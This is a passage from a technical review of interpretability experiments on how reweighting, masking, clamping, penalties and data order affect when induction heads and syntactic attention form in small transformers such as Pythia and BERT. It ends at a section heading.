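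Repetition alone was not enough for induction heads to form. In a third experiment with artificial languages, no head reached a high prefix-matching score when the underlying language made each word independent of the one before, even with both quantities at 0.9. Other measures showed some copying in those models, so they may have used a different mechanism. Near the boundary, heads formed only when a few words were much more common than the rest and the words also fell into categories whose members had similar neighbors.

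### Four weightings of the same text

Wang and Murfet changed the weight of repeated text in the loss without changing the text. Their model had three million parameters, two attention layers with eight heads each, and no feed-forward layers. They started from a copy that had already formed the induction circuit and used susceptibilities to score how each training token engaged each head. One direction in these scores separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model, and tokens that completed a repeated pattern had strongly negative values along it.

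Tokens with a value below −2 received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the arm. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received an intermediate weight. For example, a token at −1 counted half as much as usual in the weight-0 arm and 2.5 times as much in the weight-4 arm. The weights stayed fixed throughout training. Each arm had four seeds and ran for up to about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit normally forms.

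| Weight on repeated-pattern tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | almost none |
| 1 (ordinary training) | usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | earlier and with higher scores |
| 4 | earlier and with higher scores, often three heads |

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, presumably because the weight-0 arm gave the network little reward for either half of the circuit.

The intervention had side effects. On the original text, the ordinary model had the lowest loss and the weight-0 model the highest, although this comparison used one seed per arm. Removing the repeated-pattern tokens also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. None of the four arms removed an equal number of other tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the induction signal from the effect of removing training signal in general. Removing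 the induction signal is much more likely to explain the results, though, because the induction heads in particular collapsed.

Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, which is a practical obstacle. Wang and Murfet hope to reduce the computation by training a second model to predict the scores.

### Extra weight at different times

Wang and Murfet kept their weights constant, so their runs cannot show whether a repeated phrase is worth more at one point in training than at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that it is. They use the same idealized Bayesian learner as singular learning theory and consider a moment when its probability is split between an old solution $U$ and a new one $V$. Part of the influence of example $i$ on example $j$ then depends on the product

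$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of each solution and $\mu$ is an example's average loss under it. The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when the split is even and to about 0.01 when it is 99 to 1. An example should therefore matter most in the middle of a transition, especially if the two solutions disagree about it.

They checked the idea on a deep linear network like the one described earlier, which learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. They removed the example "dog" for 100 passes through the data at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt the network's learning of "cat" most, because the distinctions it was learning then still applied to both animals. Removing it around pass 6,000 helped, because the network was by then learning to tell them apart.

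Lee and colleagues retrained the 14-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of public language models, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The influence of repeated tokens on each other rose sharply just after the induction scores began to climb. The researchers then gave induction patterns extra weight during different windows of training. Doing this when the circuit was beginning to form sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more than doing it earlier. The experiment used one small model, so it would be worth repeating at other sizes.

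### Which examples build the heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, worked from the head back to the data. For a training example $z$, they estimated

$$I(z)=-\nabla_h L(z)^{\top}\,H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_h f,$$

where $f$ measures how well head $h$ does its job and $H_h$ describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients cover only that head's weights. The score is high when a training step on $z$ would move the head in a direction that improves $f$.

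The highest-scoring examples were repetitive and often looked like junk. They included XML, LaTeX, program code, database records and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. While the induction heads were forming, they either masked or duplicated the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total. Masking delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Masking or duplicating random examples made little difference. The masked and duplicated runs eventually reached similar scores.

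The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples from the smallest Pythia and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the insertion period. Patterns taken from the 160-million-weight model raised its own score by only 2.6%, so a small model may be good enough for choosing the data. With 100,000 inserted examples, however, natural text worked better than synthetic text, probably because the generated examples became repetitive. The extra data did not visibly harm general language modeling or factual recall.

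### Steady accumulation and sensitive windows

The influential examples were spread evenly over the part of training that Chen and colleagues analyzed, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. They also replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, inside the emergence window, with influential ones from earlier or later in training. All of these replacements worked better than random ones. When they masked a random 95% of the examples in the window, the induction scores still rose noticeably. They conclude that the network steadily accumulates a signal, that the heads appear once there is enough of it, and that influential examples supply it at a higher density.

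Aoyama and colleagues' equation makes the masking result less surprising. If masking 95% of a batch has the same effect as using a batch one-twentieth the size, the heads should still form, but after about three times as many updates ($20^{0.37}\approx3.0$). A random 5% of the data also contains about the same proportion of repetitive text as the full data.

Steady accumulation does not rule out the sensitive window that Lee and colleagues found. Influential examples are spread evenly through training, but the network may still respond to them more strongly at some times than at others. The replacement experiment changed where the examples came from but always inserted them at the same point in training, whereas Lee and colleagues varied when the extra weight applied.

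The two results do rule out the simplest kind of accumulation. In the mode equation from the section on exact theories, a weak strength $a$ grows exponentially at a rate set by the signal $s$. With $s=1$ and a starting strength of 0.001, the mode reaches half strength at about $3.45\tau$. Doubling the signal from time 0 to $0.5\tau$ brings this forward to $2.95\tau$, and doubling it from $\tau$ to $1.5\tau$ brings it forward to $2.94\tau$. The timing of the extra signal hardly matters while the strength is small. If induction heads formed this way, the early windows should have worked about as well as the later one.

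The difference could arise because the induction head depends on a previous-token head, so extra repetition before that head forms may be partly wasted. Attention in Zucchet and colleagues' small model has a similar delay at the start. Accumulation could therefore start late but be steady from then on. Or some of the early gain may fade before the circuit forms.

An experiment crossing the two designs would settle much of this. Researchers could draw influential examples from several stages of training and insert the same examples in one of several windows, starting well before the emergence window. They would have to keep the total extra weight equal across windows. If only the time of insertion mattered, the sensitivity would depend on the network's stage of development.

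### Comparing heads by what they do

All of these studies measure attention heads, but a head's position in the network is a poor basis for comparing runs. In Wang and Murfet's runs, the number of induction heads varied between seeds under the same weighting. One induction head can also replace another during the pretraining of a large language model. Suppose that in one run the induction score of a layer's third head falls from 0.8 at step 10,000 to 0.1 at step 50,000, while the sixth head's score rises from 0.1 to 0.8. A researcher who tracked only the third head would report that induction had faded, although the network could copy as well as before.

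Chen and colleagues' results support comparing heads by function. The examples that most influenced one induction head overlapped heavily with those for the other induction heads, and much less with those for ordinary heads. Masking or duplicating the examples chosen for one induction head changed the others too. The data seem to promote matching and copying in general, and chance probably plays a large part in which head does this.

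Taking the highest score among all heads, as Aoyama and colleagues do, solves part of the problem but can still miss a change in how the work is divided among heads. Testing the whole network's predictions on repeated random tokens helps with this if the measure is fine-grained enough. At a batch size of 512, Aoyama and colleagues' model appeared from its accuracy not to have learned to copy, because it seldom ranked the correct token first. But the correct token's average rank among the 50,257 possible tokens had improved abruptly.

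Studies also use different definitions of when induction heads form. For the batch and context sizes used to train Pythia, Aoyama and colleagues' equation gives a first bend at about 390 updates, while Chen and colleagues treat steps 1,400 to 1,500 as part of the emergence window. Error in the equation may explain some of the gap, but the first bend in a curve also comes before its steep part. Comparing an intervention in one study with a baseline from another would therefore be unwise.

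### Acceleration and prevention

Most of the evidence in this section fits the view that reweighting text changes how soon induction heads form. Duplicating influential text makes them form earlier, masking it for a limited time makes them form later, and the runs end with similar scores. Extra weight throughout training also makes the heads form earlier, and the networks end with more and stronger ones. By this report's standard, that still counts as the same mechanism, because the difference is in how many heads do the matching and copying.

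In the weight-0 runs, by contrast, the heads were almost absent when training stopped, so the networks had a different mechanism for repeated text, or none. But the researchers had removed most of the signal for the whole run, so the suppressed and ordinary networks never trained on the same final data. The result shows that induction heads need a sustained signal from repetition, but not that a network deprived of that signal early on has lost the ability to form them.

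The network would probably form induction heads later if the ordinary text weights were restored. Unlike the networks in the two-cue example, it still predicts repeated phrases badly, so it would have a large error to correct. The runs in which Chen and colleagues masked influential text for a limited period also caught up. A direct test would be to restore the ordinary text weights in the suppressed runs at step 20,000 and continue training for much longer. If the heads appeared, this would show that the reweighting had only delayed them.

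It is also unclear whether forming induction heads earlier produces a better or different network in the end. Aoyama and colleagues compared final losses after a billion tokens at a fixed context length. Larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes. Batch size affects much more than induction heads, so this is little evidence about the heads themselves. The researchers leave open whether models that form the heads sooner converge to similar solutions. Wang and Murfet's weighting would test this better because it doesn't change the batch size. After the heads have formed, researchers could train both the weight-4 and weight-1 networks on ordinary weights for a long time, then check whether the extra heads remain and whether removing them changes the two networks' answers in different ways.

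## Suppressing an early structure to see what depends on it

Making induction heads form sooner matters most if other abilities depend on them. The main reason to think they do is timing. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a sequence minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period.

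Induction heads may have caused in-context learning to improve abruptly. Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the network learned something more general at that point, such as how to combine the work of different layers, and that this made both the heads and the improvement possible. One way to decide is to block the heads during training and change as little else as possible. If the improvement still appears on schedule, it did not depend on the heads. If it fails to appear, either the heads were a prerequisite or the block damaged something else.

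Ablating the heads only after training shows whether the network relies on them, but not whether it could have learned the ability without them. Other parts of the network may have adapted to a head's output during training, so removing the head can break computations that could have developed without it.

Researchers have four main ways to block or supply a structure during training:

| Method | What it changes | Main risk |
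|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Adds a cost to the loss when the structure appears | The network does the same job in another form |
| Masking | Removes the training signal that rewards the structure | Other useful signal disappears too |
| Clamping | Fixes some internal values at every training step | The fixed values may be unlike any the network would produce |
| New architecture | Makes the structure easier or harder to build | The change may help or hurt in other ways |

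### Attention that follows grammar

BERT is a language model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. At the word "nests" in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this *syntactic attention structure* and tests whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

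They measured the structure by how often the best attention head for each type of relation picked out the right related word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The network should give the correct sentence in each pair the higher probability, for example preferring "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself", so guessing scores 50%.

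In ordinary training, both measures rose abruptly during one steep drop in the loss, the attention structure first and the grammar scores just after. That order suggests that the grammar scores depend on the attention structure, but among 25 public copies of BERT trained from different seeds, those with more grammatical attention had neither a lower loss nor better grammar scores.

To intervene, the researchers first had a parsing program mark which words in the training text were grammatically linked. They then added a term to the loss:

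$$L=L_{\text{fill-in}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}}\Big(\max_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}+\max_h \alpha^{h}_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives word $j$ when processing word $i$, and the maximum runs over every head in every layer. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between linked words and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds, with BLiMP accuracy as a fraction.

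| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training raised the loss and lowered the grammar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little too strong. The suppressed networks still scored above 50%, so they had learned some grammar in another way. The gap at 300,000 steps is 0.13, and each score has a standard error of 0.05, so the gap is less than two of its own standard errors. Better evidence comes from runs where the researchers changed when the structure formed. The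 grammar scores always began to rise after the structure appeared.

Promoting the structure lowered the loss early in training but left it much higher later, and the grammar scores changed little.

### The strategy that fills the gap

In the suppressed networks, the loss first dropped sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues infer that these networks were using another strategy, which normally competes with syntactic attention. They think it uses words from across a long passage and relies less on nearby grammar. The suppressed networks first improved at filling in words from long contexts, and only later from short ones. Their attention also concentrated on a few words that were often far away.

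Lifting the penalty partway through training had very different effects depending on when it happened:

- **At step 3,000**, before the alternative strategy began to form, the grammatical structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training.
- **While the alternative strategy was forming**, the networks ended up worse on every measure than those released earlier or later.
- **Well after it had formed**, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, and the loss stayed higher than in ordinary training.

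The gain from lifting the penalty at step 3,000 was small and temporary. The researchers picked that release time because it gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, so chance probably exaggerated the gain a little. By 300,000 steps the advantage was no longer statistically significant, so the benefit was faster training. Networks trained with the temporary penalty still differed from ordinary networks in their output probabilities, slightly more than two ordinary networks with different seeds differ from each other, but their internal representations had become about as similar as those of two ordinary networks.

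The late releases come closer to a mechanism effect, because these networks then trained on the same data and loss as the ordinary ones and still lacked the structure. Similarly, when networks first trained on sequences that only CIWL could solve, in-context learning never appeared after a late switch to the standard data. But Chen and colleagues compared the release times at step 100,000 and at 50,000 steps after each release, which may be too soon to tell a permanent loss from a long delay.

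They also suggest that these results explain why curricula seldom help large models. Simple early data would encourage simple strategies, which speed up learning at first and later interfere with it. The experiment supports this idea only weakly, because it changed the loss and not the data, and because the benefit of avoiding the simple strategy disappeared with more training.

### Training without a reward for copying

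Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning in a language model with one billion weights. Wang and Murfet's reweighting experiment, done at about the same time, was about how to control whether the heads form, not about which other abilities depend on them. Şahin and colleagues also changed which tokens count in the loss, but they used a simpler rule to choose them. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the loss leaves out every position $j$ in the set

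$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}.$$

In "the cat sat and the cat ran", the rule removes only the second "cat", because "the cat" has occurred before. The rule removed 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

The copying test used 25 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below that of an ordinary model trained on the same text. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point. One head in the HAPAX model did, and it formed gradually.

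They then gave both models 34 tasks that are not meant to be solved by copying from the prompt, which Şahin and colleagues call *abstractive*. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the model should answer "Cairo". Each prompt had five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also ran a version that excluded examples with the same answer as the question.

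| Accuracy on abstractive tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Four word tasks (such as plurals and past tenses), either version | 30.3% | about 40% |
| Eight translation tasks, either version | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
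| Three sentence-level tasks, answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The abstractive ability therefore does not need the burst of induction heads that normally comes before it. In two further seeds, both kinds of model scored below 3% on the second version of the tasks until about step 3,000, and then improved together. The ordinary models had completed their induction transition by about step 1,600. A researcher who watched only ordinary training would have seen copying come before abstractive learning and could easily have concluded that one led to the other.

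### What the masking also taught

The higher scores of the HAPAX model are harder to interpret. Its loss counts a position only if the next token has not already followed the current token in that text. A network that minimizes this loss should therefore give "sat" almost no probability after the second "cat" in the example. This means HAPAX trains the network to avoid copying, which goes further than removing the reward for it.

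This would explain why the model became worse at continuing repeated passages of natural text as training went on. It would also explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. A head has to find the earlier continuation before it can suppress it, so part of the induction circuit stays useful.

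The same habit gives the HAPAX model an advantage when the examples never contain the right answer. In a prompt with several country–capital pairs, "Athens" and "Beijing" have both already followed a colon, and the model has learned to avoid them. The effect is largest for tasks with few possible answers. On sentiment classification, excluding the right answer from the examples cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. The comparison of 22.1% against 15.1% is therefore weak evidence about which model learns better from examples. The word and translation tasks give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer barely changed either model's score. The HAPAX model scored higher on both.

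Şahin and colleagues checked whether the loss of copying came from training on fewer tokens by training another model with the same number of masked positions in each sequence, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. This control works well for copying, but the researchers lacked the resources to run it to the end of training, so it doesn't show how random masking would have affected the abstractive tasks by then.

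The main comparison uses one seed per arm, and its error margins reflect only the choice of test questions. The two extra seeds, run on different hardware with a different number format, gave similar results for induction heads and for the timing of abstractive learning. A single pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed the same pattern: on standard prompts, HAPAX scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. These results reasonably support the claim that the ability survives, but they are too little evidence to establish that HAPAX improves it.

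A stricter version of the method also masked pairs of tokens that only resembled an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of all tokens. Copying fell by 89%, but accuracy on the standard abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9%. Şahin and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of useful training signal. Another possible explanation is that abstractive tasks depend partly on looser kinds of copying, which Olsson and colleagues suspected drive most in-context learning. Randomly masking 52.5% of the tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

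### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

The BERT and HAPAX experiments remove something, but clamping can also supply a part of the network, so that the rest learns as though that part already existed. Zucchet and colleagues did this by giving a new network the attention patterns of a partly trained one. Singh and colleagues had earlier used clamping to find out why the loss in their two-layer network plateaus and then suddenly drops.

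A simplified version of their toy model has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which stand for three parts of a circuit. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, so the network succeeds only when the product is 1. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc),$$

and the other two in the same way. While $b$ and $c$ are small, $a$ barely moves. Suppose that every part still to be learned starts at 0.01, and that a clamped part is fixed at 1. The table gives the time until the product reaches one half.

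| Parts left to learn | Time to half |
|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 99 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 4.6 |
| $a$ only | 0.7 |

With one part left, there is no plateau at all, and the error shrinks smoothly from the start. A plateau under clamping is therefore a sign that at least two unfinished parts are still waiting for each other. Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real network, restricted to its strongest induction head:

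| Supplied by clamping | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer's job | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop of about 75,000 |
| Copying the label to the output | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 |
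| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

These results identify the three subcircuits from the first section, which perform the previous-token step in the first layer, match query to key, and copy the label. All three delay the transition in this network, including copying, which earlier accounts had mostly treated as easy.

Clamping also showed how the training data affect when the network learns matching and copying. Adding more types of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying. Adding more possible labels made copying much slower to learn and did not affect matching. Both changes delayed the sudden drop in the full network's loss, but for different reasons, which could not be identified from the loss curve alone.

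The team also used the method to suppress heads, training networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Each head could learn the task alone, though more slowly, so the task doesn't depend on any particular one. The experiments used a small network and 50 types of image, and the clamped parts worked perfectly from the first step, which doesn't happen in normal training. The results show which parts have to form before others, but don't predict how long the delays would be in a language model.

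### An induction circuit in a single layer

An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form an induction circuit, because the circuit's two heads have to be in different layers. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with a small change to the architecture. Each head $h$ could blend the key at position $j$ with the key just before it:

$$k^h_j\ \leftarrow\ \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

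The network learns $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. A head that puts all the weight on the earlier key can find the token that followed a match without relying on another layer.

Easier access to the previous token was enough, by this measure, for one-layer models to develop the in-context learning they ordinarily lack. With this change, deeper models also developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result weakens the shared-cause explanation for small models, since a one-layer network has no layers to combine.

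However, the sudden jump in this measure mostly reflects the arrival of copying, which is what induction heads do by definition. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens using only text in which copying could predict neither token, the jump in the ordinary model disappeared, and the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one. Olsson and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the circuit causes this kind of improvement, but it provides little evidence about tasks such as naming a capital city.

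### Prerequisite or coincidence

Suppression damaged grammar in BERT but left abstractive learning largely intact in the HAPAX models, most likely because only BERT's suppressed structure directly supports the ability researchers tested. To choose between "themselves" and "himself", a network has to find the noun that the pronoun refers to, and attention between grammatically related words helps it do this directly. To answer "Cairo", a network has to work out from the examples that the task is to name capitals, then recall the right one. Copying an earlier string doesn't help with either step.

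Other heads seem to do the first of those steps. Earlier research had identified *function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. These heads still formed in the HAPAX models, which were trained with the reward for copying masked, and ablating them harmed abstractive learning more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

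The interventions also differ. The BERT penalty applied to any attention between linked words, which are often adjacent, so it probably discouraged attention to nearby words in general. The suppressed networks did attend less to neighboring words. Some of the lost grammatical ability may come from this rather than from the loss of grammatical attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely tied to the structure, but argue that it was specific enough to make this a minor problem. A control like HAPAX's random masking would be more convincing. For BERT, this could mean penalizing attention between random pairs of words that are as far apart as the linked ones.

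### When a substitute forms

A network that cannot use one structure may build another that does the same job. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads with a penalty much like the one used on BERT, which raised the loss whenever heads showed the prefix-matching pattern. When they applied it to repeated random tokens, the network learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept copying natural text. When they applied it to the training text, the prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the network still learned to copy random sequences, using heads that read the information from a position one token away from the usual one.

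They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million weights, this produced about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as ordinary training did. Copying still lowered the loss on the training text, so the network kept forming new heads to do it. Masking the loss where copying would help works better, though some copying seems to have returned. The HAPAX model's accuracy on random tokens was about 14% of the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and about 34% at the end.

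Both kinds of result are hard to interpret because a network may develop a substitute for the suppressed structure. If an ability disappears, the network may not have had time to find a replacement. If the ability survives, the ordinary network may still rely on the suppressed structure while the altered one uses a substitute. There are signs of this in the HAPAX models. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, but the HAPAX model's accuracy declined gradually as the researchers removed more previous-token heads. The two models reached similar scores on abstractive tasks, perhaps by partly different mechanisms.

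Chen, Luo and Pan found that text rich in repetition makes induction heads form earlier. In the HAPAX experiments, however, abstractive learning began at about the same time with and without the usual burst of induction heads, so there is little reason to expect that a curriculum that speeds up the heads would also make abstractive learning start earlier.

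## Language-model pretraining runs with the same data in different orders

Suppressing a circuit shows what depends on it, but nobody would train a useful language model that way. Reordering the text is more practical because it keeps all the data and training signal and costs very little. Zhang and colleagues scored the difficulty of ten billion tokens on one rented machine for less than two dollars per difficulty measure. Language models usually read their training text once, so the order determines what a model has seen at any point in the run.

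### Sorting text by its words

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models with between 14 million and one billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and gave every model of a given size the same samples, either shuffled or sorted from low to high by one of three scores:

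- **Age of acquisition:** the average age at which people learn the sample's words.
- **Word frequency:** the average frequency of its words in everyday English, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Verb variation:** the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. A sample with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, scores 5.

At one billion weights, they could afford only the shuffled and verb-variation runs.

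All three scores rise with trained models' loss on a sample (the correlations average 0.62 to 0.76), so the sorted runs go roughly from easy to hard. The easy end contains a lot of source code, markup and tables rather than simple English, because the scoring software gives a zero to tokens missing from its dictionaries and such text has many of them. This text is also easy for models to predict. The top of the verb-variation scale includes Spanish–English verb lists.

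### Five phases of training

To compare how the models developed, Elgaar and Amiri fitted a *hidden Markov model*. This kind of model assumes that a system is always in one of a few unobserved states, that each state tends to produce its own kind of measurement, and that the system moves between states with fixed probabilities. Here $x_t$ is a list of measurements at checkpoint $t$ and $z_t$ is the state at that checkpoint. The probability of a whole run is

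$$p(x,z)=\prod_t p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\;\mathcal N(x_t;\mu_{z_t},\Sigma_{z_t}),$$

where each state has its own average $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. The fitting procedure looks for the states and transition probabilities that make the observed runs most likely. It can then label each checkpoint with a state.

Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements at each checkpoint. Nine are statistics on the sizes of the weights and biases, such as the mean and variance. The other five summarize the weight matrices, mainly through singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The researchers fitted one model jointly to the 14-million-weight networks trained in all four orders, and five states scored best on two standard criteria.

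The runs went through the same sequence of phases, but the frequency-sorted runs spent longer in the second phase and the runs with the other two sorted orders spent longer in the third. This looks like a difference in pace, because the fit showed no state that only the curriculum runs visited. It could have shown one if a curriculum had sent the network along its own path.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. It comes only from the smallest network, and the sizes of weights probably drift in much the same direction in any run of one architecture. The 14 measurements also say little about what a matrix does. Take one 3×3 matrix that moves each of three numbers one place forward, and another that moves each one place back:

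$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices contain three 1s and six 0s, have zeros on the diagonal, and have singular values that all equal 1. All 14 statistics are therefore the same for both, although the matrices do opposite things. Two networks could similarly share all five phases and still use different circuits. Detecting the difference would require the tests described earlier, such as prefix-matching scores, ablation, or inputs for which competing rules predict different outputs.

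### Benefits that shrink with size

Elgaar and Amiri also tracked the *gradient noise scale*, which is the variance of the gradient divided by the squared length of its average. A high value means that different batches would move the weights in different directions. In models with 14 to 70 million weights, the shuffled runs tended to have noisier gradients than the sorted ones, especially late in training. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that sorting helps by postponing the samples with the noisiest gradients. But a sorted run reads those samples at the end, so under this explanation its advantage should be largest early in training.

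Another measure, *singular entropy*, describes the output layer, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value's share of the total and there are $r$ of them, the measure is

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log(r\,p_i).$$

The measure is zero when all the singular values are equal and rises as a few of them dominate. With four values, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.22, close to the maximum of 1.39. In models of up to 160 million weights, the measure rose sharply late in training in the shuffled runs but not in the sorted runs. The shuffled runs' loss also got worse after improving. The orders differed little at 410 million and one billion weights. With 10 to 60 billion tokens, most of the small models looked alike regardless of order.

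Data order sometimes made a large difference on the BLiMP grammar tests. The table shows final accuracy in percent for three of them, chosen because differences recurred there.

| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words replacing an object, sorted by verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Same test, shuffled | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
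| "At least" and "at most", sorted by frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| Same test, shuffled | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Scope of "only", sorted by frequency | 58.9 | 70.0 | 26.6 | 71.7 | 64.0 |
| Same test, shuffled | 61.3 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 54.4 | 78.7 |

The verb-variation order consistently did better on question words in the three smallest models, but this advantage disappeared in the larger ones. On the last test, sorting by frequency lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average, but the individual gaps ranged from 34 points worse to 17 points better. Only the two smallest model sizes had three seeds, so much of this may be noise.

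### Direction and subject matter

The reversed curriculum mentioned earlier was the verb-variation order, in a model with 31 million weights. Reversing it removed the late accuracy advantage over shuffling, but the model's singular entropy still ended well below the shuffled run's. Going from easy to hard therefore can't be the only reason the sorted runs avoided the late rise in entropy.

The gap in accuracy could come from what each model was trained on last. The low-to-high order ends with text rich in verbs, much of it from the web, while the reversed order ends with code and markup. The benchmarks are questions in English, so the model trained on web text last has an advantage regardless of what came before. Neither run ended with a long stretch of shuffled text, which would have removed this difference.

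The orders also differ in subject matter. The frequency order puts more code and programming questions early, more medical abstracts near the middle and more web pages late, while the shuffled run keeps a steady mixture. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty from those of these shifts. They suggest sorting within each source, or matching the mixture of sources at every stage of training.

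### An early dose of circuit-building text

*What Should Data Teach?*, by a team at Tencent, controls for subject matter. In its main experiment, two models of 1.485 billion weights were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same initial weights and the same subject areas at each point in training. Only the order of individual samples differed. The curriculum run began with 1.2 billion tokens of text chosen to build the induction circuit, while in the ordinary run those samples were scattered among the rest.

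The researchers chose the text in three steps:

1. They trained a separate model of 350 million weights and saved it while its circuit was forming.
2. They ranked natural text by mechanistic data attribution, the influence score that Chen, Luo and Pan used on Pythia. One ranking was for the part that records the previous token (*binding*) and another for the part that finds the earlier match (*matching*).
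3. They put text that ranked high on both first, which made up 40% of the prefix, followed by text that ranked high on matching alone.

For the opening part, a sample's rank is the lower of its two percentiles, so a sample at the 75th percentile on both ranks above one at the 95th on binding and the 60th on matching. The aim is to teach a prerequisite before the step that depends on it.

The team reports *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out text. The ordinary model finished at 12.558 after 100 billion tokens. The curriculum model reached 12.550 after 82 billion tokens and 12.503 after 100 billion. The curve is almost flat by then, so the saving of 18 billion tokens corresponds to a final gap of only 0.4%. After three billion tokens, three pairs of runs with different initial weights had shown gains of 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The long comparison has only one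 run of each model, so chance could account for some of its smaller gap.

### What kind of effect the prefix had

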